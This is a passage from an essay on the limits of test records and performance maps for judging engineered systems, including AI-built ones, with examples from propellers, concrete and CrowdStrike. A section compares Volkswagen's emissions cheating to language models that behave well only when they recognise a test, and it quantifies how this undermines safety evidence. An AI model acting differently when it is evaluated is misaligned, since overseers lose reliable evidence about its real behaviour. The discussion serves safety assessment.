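| Evolved circuit | 1,800 bits | Chip, position, temperature | Output for two tones | Abrupt | None that was usable | Other chips, heat and cold |
| Radio layouts | Metal tiles | Materials, usually one layer | Signal passed and reflected | Sometimes abrupt | Maxwell's equations | Some proposed layouts, caught in simulation |
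| Neural-network training | Size, data, learning rate, batch | Schedule, optimiser, type of text | Loss | Smooth | μP for width | The old trend, in 2026 |
| Fine-tuned models | Training examples, prompts | Often the form of the questions | Capability, some bad behaviour | Can change sharply with wording | Partial analysis of internal features | Bad behaviour that standard questions missed |
| AI-written software | Inputs, edits | Often the build or platform | Test results | Abrupt | Older programs; a few proofs | Cases that no test covered |

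Most of these failures came from something the tests had held fixed, an outcome nobody had measured, or settings beyond the tested range. Hardly any came from estimating a value between two measured ones. Software is the main exception, because two almost identical inputs can give quite different results.

### Between tested points

Suppose performance $f$ cannot change by more than $L$ for each unit of a parameter. Then an engineer who uses the value measured at $x_i$ as an estimate for a new setting $x$ can limit the error:

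$$|f(x)-f(x_i)| \le L\,|x-x_i|$$

Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. To see how much depends on it, take a propeller with a pitch ratio of 0.8, which Durand and Lesley's grid did not include. At $V/ND = 0.80$ they measured efficiencies of 0.666 for a pitch ratio of 0.7 and 0.786 for 0.9, so the natural estimate is halfway, at 0.726. Each neighbour is 0.1 away, and together they leave these possibilities:

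| Assumed $L$ (efficiency per unit of pitch ratio) | Possible efficiency at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.726 |
| 1.41 | 0.645 to 0.807 |
| 2.82 | 0.504 to 0.948 |

The slope between the two neighbours is 0.6, but $L$ must be at least 1.41 to cover the whole chart, because efficiency rises that steeply between pitch ratios of 0.5 and 0.7 at $V/ND = 0.65$. An $L$ of 2.82 is also consistent with the figures, and would make the chart nearly useless for the new propeller.

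More measurements do not entirely solve this problem. Keslin (2026) proves in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that, for noisy simulations, a lower limit on $L$ calculated from the samples approaches the true value as the number of sampled points grows. But an engineer needs an upper limit, and no finite sample of a continuous range gives one, since the steepest stretch may lie between two points. The engineer has to get the upper limit from theory or assume it.

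This matters most when the tests are dangerous. An engineer tuning the controller of a real machine, for example, wants to try only settings that keep it stable. SafeOpt-type algorithms start from settings known to be safe and work outwards, using a statistical estimate of how bad each new setting could be. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that most implementations replace the proper error limits on this estimate with a rule of thumb, which removes the guarantee of safety. Calculating the proper limits requires a number describing how complicated the unknown function is, and engineers have no established way to derive it from what they know about a machine. In numerical experiments, wrong values for this number led the algorithm to try unsafe settings.

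Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on $L$ and a limit on the measurement noise. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that safety should rest on assumptions a user can interpret and verify. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as the number it replaces. That is true if the engineer has only data, but $L$ has the advantage that an engineer may be able to work it out from physics or a detailed simulation, much as Munk's comparison of propellers with wings gave a reason to expect smooth curves.

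For many programs, no useful $L$ exists. In Bun, a one-byte difference could turn success into a crash, so a passing test was no evidence that even the most similar case would work.

Extrapolation is riskier still, because the distance $d$ from the last measurement keeps growing and there is no measurement on the other side. A fitted formula can hide this by giving a definite answer anywhere. Naser (2025), in *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, discusses Abrams's law, which relates the strength of concrete to the ratio $w$ of water to cement by weight. With typical constants, the strength after 28 days in megapascals is

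$$\frac{96.55}{8.2^{\,w}}$$

At a water-to-cement ratio of 0.5, the formula gives a strength of about 34. It gives its highest strength, 96.55, for a mixture with no water, which would never set. Naser explains that at very low ratios some of the cement lacks the water it needs to react, so the concrete is weaker than the law predicts.

### How many combinations to test

Durand and Lesley could test every combination in their grid because there were only 48. With 20 features of two values each, there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. At 20 minutes of readings per propeller, the Stanford wind tunnel would have had to run day and night for 40 years to test them all. A computer that runs one test a second would finish in 12 days, but with 40 features it would need about 35,000 years.

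Engineers can often run far fewer tests than there are combinations of settings. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors caused most software failures. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. If that limit holds for a given program, testers need to cover only the combinations of values for every set of six settings.

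Eight tests are enough to cover every pair of settings for 20 features that can each be on or off. Each feature follows a different schedule, off in the first test and on in exactly four of the other seven. There are 35 such schedules, more than enough for 20 features. Any two features then occur in all four combinations. Both are off in the first test. Both are on in at least one later test, because four and four add up to more than seven. Each is also on at least once while the other is off, because their schedules differ but have the same number of "on" settings.

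Testing every combination of values for every set of six two-valued features takes at least $2^6=64$ tests, and usually many more. But NIST gives the number of tests as proportional to $v^t\log n$, where $n$ is the number of features, $v$ is the number of values each feature can take, and $t$ is the number of features in each combination. Going from 20 features to 40 therefore increases the number of tests by only about a quarter.

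These tests can reveal a failure, but they don't measure performance at the combinations they skip. They also cover only the values that someone has listed. The limit of six comes from failures that people have found in software, so it may not hold for an object like Thompson's circuit, which was designed by a search algorithm with no requirement to keep parts separate.

### Two changes that are harmless alone

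A failure at the security company CrowdStrike shows how two harmless changes can combine to do damage. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors Windows computers for signs of an attack. A program on each computer, called the sensor, compares activity with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out in frequent updates.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of pattern, introduced that February, had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every pattern accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July the company released a pattern that did check the 21st field, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read the missing value.

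| | Sensor supplies 21 values | Sensor supplies 20 values |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern ignores the 21st field | Works | Works |
| Pattern checks the 21st field | Works | Windows crashes |

If $y$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, an engineer who tested each change alone and added up the effects would predict $0+0=0$. The size of the interaction is the difference between the real result and that prediction:

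$$I = y_{AB}-y_A-y_B+y_0 = 1-0-0+0 = 1$$

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern with 12 automated cases chosen to represent normal use, run a stress test, and sent several patterns to customers. These earlier updates "performed as expected in production", according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). But all 12 cases accepted anything in the 21st field, so more cases of the same kind would also have missed the fault. A pairwise test would have caught it only if someone had listed a specific value for that field as a setting to try. CrowdStrike now requires every field to be tested with a specific value.

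### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean tests support a limit of 1 in 100, and 3,000 support 1 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for medical trials with more than 30 patients in which a suspected side effect did not appear. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that regulators want companies to use it for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. It also warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, as one would expect of an upper limit.

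The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a clean record would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the system is good enough, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Even a long record without failures may be far too short to show that a system is safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might aim for one fatal accident in 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, it would have to drive 30 billion miles without a fatal accident to show that it meets this target. That is about 1,500 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven on public roads by 2020. Wide use causes a similar problem for language models. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test prompts and then answers a million questions a day, the test record is compatible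 with 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to get more information from a limited number of tests. The researchers estimate the probability that each test question produces the bad behaviour, even when it is tiny. They then use the highest probabilities to extrapolate how the risk grows as a model answers more questions. This is more informative than counting failures, but it still assumes that future questions will resemble past ones.

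The tests must also be independent. If every test comes with nine near-copies, 3,000 tests provide only about as much evidence as 300. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice, but that in some situations passing every test should give less confidence than failing a few, presumably because an unbroken run of passes may mean that the tests repeat one another. The rule does not apply to Bun's test suite, because programmers chose the tests instead of drawing them at random from what users do.

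A system's safety record is weaker evidence after the system or its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much a self-driving car's safe winter driving should count towards its safety in summer. They assumed that an assessor was 90 per cent sure the car would be at least as safe in summer. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted only as much as about 120 summer ones. Their example kept the car itself the same, but they say that software updates and retraining also put old evidence in doubt. They leave that calculation to future work.

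After fixing a fault, engineers must also decide whether to keep the old test record or start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, count the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose a program fails on its 1,000th test and the target is a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Starting again takes 3,000 tests without a failure. With one failure on record, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ tests is about $4.74/n$, so the program needs 4,740 tests in total, or 3,740 more. If the failure had come on test 2,500, starting again would take longer, so a careful engineer could calculate both numbers and run the larger number of tests.

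### What the tests left out

This arithmetic assumes that the tests covered the right parameters and recorded the right outcomes. Zwart notes that parameter variation begins with identifying all the relevant variables. If some condition $z$ had the value $z_0$ in every test, the map gives $f(x,z_0)$. A user working at another value, $z_1$, needs $f(x,z_1)$, and tests at $z_0$ don't limit how far the two can differ, however many are run. Varying more conditions helps, as it did for Thompson, but testers can only choose to vary the conditions they think of.

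An unmeasured outcome affects the rule for clean records. If testers would notice only a share $s$ of the failures that occur, then $n$ tests without a noticed failure give

$$p \le \frac{3}{sn}$$

With 3,000 tests and a one-in-ten chance of noticing each failure ($s = 0.1$), the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A benchmark of arithmetic problems has almost no chance of revealing deception, so its $s$ for deception is practically zero and it gives no useful limit on deception, however many problems it contains. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, as well as how many patients it had.

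Failure records with too little detail can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening twice unnecessarily and missing two dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four dangers. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

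### The argument for relying on maps

These conditions are demanding, but AI might make them easier to meet. The argument that maps are enough for AI-built systems has four premises:

1. To change a system safely, an engineer needs only correct answers about what would happen if something changed.
2. Performance maps give those answers.
3. AI can run far more tests than people could, so the maps can be thorough.
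4. Engineers can make changes small and reversible, so the remaining mistakes will do little harm.

Several writers support the first premise. Nightingale (2014) argues in *What is Technology?* that people can know how to produce an effect without knowing how it comes about. In the 1950s doctors used xenon as an anaesthetic, although nobody understood how people lose consciousness and chemists thought xenon did not react chemically. Pitt judges knowledge by whether people can act on it successfully, so he rates engineering handbooks highly. Naser notes that building codes are full of fitted formulas with little basis in physics. He suggests that engineers are somewhat inconsistent if they trust these formulas but reject machine-learning models for lacking a physical justification. He grants that engineers can trace the influence of each variable in a short formula, and that the formulas in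 codes have known limits and have been used for decades.

The first premise is a problem because someone has to know which questions to ask. BASF's engineers had no reason to ask about the steel from their catalyst tests alone. Engineers who understand a mechanism can think of a question before anything goes wrong, as Biermann and Hartman did with steep blade settings.

Theories leave things out too, as Parent's and Puckett's did, so defenders of maps have a strong reply to anyone who would trust a theory without testing it. Still, Vincenti's team knew that Puckett had assumed frictionless air, so they knew where to look when his prediction failed. A table of scores for Thompson's circuits would have contained no such clue. The first premise seems acceptable only if "correct answers" includes answers about harms that nobody has thought of yet, which makes the second premise much harder to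 establish.

### Systems that recognise a test

Even a thorough performance map misleads if the system behaves differently when someone is measuring it. This problem is older than modern AI. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but repeating them would not have revealed the cars' emissions on the road.

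Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could come to behave similarly without anyone intending it. Its answers depend on everything in the prompt, and test prompts often differ from real ones. They may be unusually tidy or describe a fictional company. Whether the model is being tested then becomes an omitted parameter, with the same value in every test.

The fine-tuned models of Dubiński and colleagues show that such a gap can be large. They misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data. The usual test questions lacked that cue, so the difference in behaviour did not depend on the models detecting a test. A model that can detect when it is being tested could respond to much subtler cues.

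A simple calculation shows what this does to a clean record. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share $r$ of them. Only the other tests provide evidence about real use, so the limit becomes

$$p_{\text{use}} \le \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 99 per cent of 3,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises them all, the tests set no limit. The tester also has to know $r$, which is hard to establish if the model's own account of its behaviour may be unreliable.

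One good response is to base the tests on real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests building test sets from earlier users' questions or running a small trial release. Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's discrepancy in much the same way, by measuring exhaust on the road. This works well for fairly common harms that people can tolerate for a while, but less well for a harm that nobody can accept even once.

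It is also harder with a system that acts on its surroundings, because a recording does not contain the consequences of a different action. Salako and Muhammad describe this difficulty for their monitor. If it brakes and nothing happens, the recording does not show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually with a simulation of how the car and other road users behave, so their answer depends partly on a theory of traffic.

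Testers can also look inside the model for signals, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, that might reveal whether it behaves well only when tested. Adding such signals to a map would be sensible, but it would rely on some knowledge of the mechanism, which the argument was supposed not to require.

### What a thousand times more tests would buy

The third premise is the easiest to accept as fact, since agents already run hundreds of experiments in a day or two and automated software tests can number in the billions. How much this much testing helps depends on what the engineer wants to know.

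| Question | Effect of 1,000 times as many tests |
|---|---|
| How common could an unseen failure be? | The upper limit falls by a factor of 1,000 |
| How many two-valued features can engineers test in every combination? | Ten more, since $2^{10}\approx1{,}000$ |
| How large is the error between points on a grid of six continuous parameters? | It falls by a factor of about 3, since $1{,}000^{1/6}\approx3.2$ |
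| What is the effect of an omitted parameter? | No improvement |

The third row assumes the engineer already knows $L$. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating $L$ also gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

AI can choose its tests, however, by using NIST's method to cover small combinations of parameters or by searching directly for inputs that cause failures. It might also identify conditions that no person would have listed. This seems the best reason for optimism about maps, since it addresses omitted parameters and not just the number of tests. Such a search can't show that there are no failures, though, and the failures it finds are not a random sample, so they can't be used directly to estimate how often users will encounter one.

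Knowledge of the design can save a lot of testing. Zhao and colleagues give a way to combine test results with what an assessor already believes, while assuming the worst about everything the assessor has not specified. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before the tests, that the failure rate is no higher than a very low value $\varepsilon$. After $n$ clean tests, the assessor can be confident that the rate is no higher than $p$ to at least the degree

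$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If $\theta$ is 90 per cent, $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000 and $p$ is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 755 tests without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three requires 3,000, though its 95 per cent means something different. In a self-driving car, the initial confidence might come from a simple safety system that only has to stop the vehicle and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Someone has to understand that system well enough to justify the 90 per cent. Salako and Zhao warn that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may gain nothing from testing, because even favourable results can eventually lower that confidence.

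### Small steps and undoing them

The fourth premise describes something that engineers already do. Salako and Muhammad cite a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that releases self-driving cars in stages, so that few people are at risk while the evidence is thin. The rule for clean records shows why this is attractive. After $n$ uses without a failure, the upper limit is $3/n$. If the next stage has $g$ times as many uses, the expected number of failures in it is at most about

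$$\frac{3}{n}\times gn = 3g$$

If each stage is ten times as large as the last, that comes to 30 failures, whether the stage has 3,000 uses or 3 million. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its crash, and now waits to see the effects of each stage before starting the next.

But a change that looks small may have a large effect. One wrong number in the translation of Bun made large projects crash, and a single field crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers. The number of altered lines or bits is a poor predictor of how much the behaviour will change, unless the engineer has some version of $L$ to relate them.

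Undoing a change does not always undo the harm, either. Ten days after the faulty update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again, but its customers had lost the use of their computers in the meantime. An agent that sends money or publishes private data may do something irreversible. Other failures, such as a road wearing out ten years early, appear too late for a staged release to catch.

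Small changes can also add up, as they could in Thompson's circuit even when each one passed its test. Engineers can guard against this by comparing every new version with the original as well as the previous one. They can also keep the old version ready and first use the new one where a failure would do little harm. With these precautions, the fourth premise is reasonable for much ordinary software, including programs like Bun, but it is much weaker for systems whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

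### Whether an AI-made theory would be easier to understand

Readers convinced by these objections may want a theory as well as a map. But if an AI built the system, an AI might also have to supply the theory, and people might find that theory no easier to understand than the map. Naser expects that as machine learning makes better predictions, we will understand the physical mechanism less. He also describes a "Rashomon effect", in which different methods of explaining a model contradict one another or the physics.

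AI-made theories can be easy to understand. Naser also uses a program to search for a readable formula for the strength of concrete, based on data from 1,030 mixtures. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule fits on one line. But a short rule may not exist for every system, and we can't rely on an AI to find one when it does.

For some purposes, people don't need to follow the whole explanation. Engineers trust Maxwell's equations even for metal layouts that nobody can explain, because physicists have tested those equations for well over a century. A new theory from an AI would have no such history, but engineers could test its predictions on systems and conditions that the AI had not used to build it. If the theory kept passing, it would offer predictions outside the tested range, which the original map did not, even if nobody found the theory intuitive.

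Understanding matters more for noticing what a theory leaves out. Smeaton could spot what Parent had left out because he could follow Parent's reasoning. If only an AI can follow a theory, only an AI can notice this kind of omission. It may well be better at this than people. But if the AI system might behave differently under test, engineers would need a way to check its report without relying on the same system.
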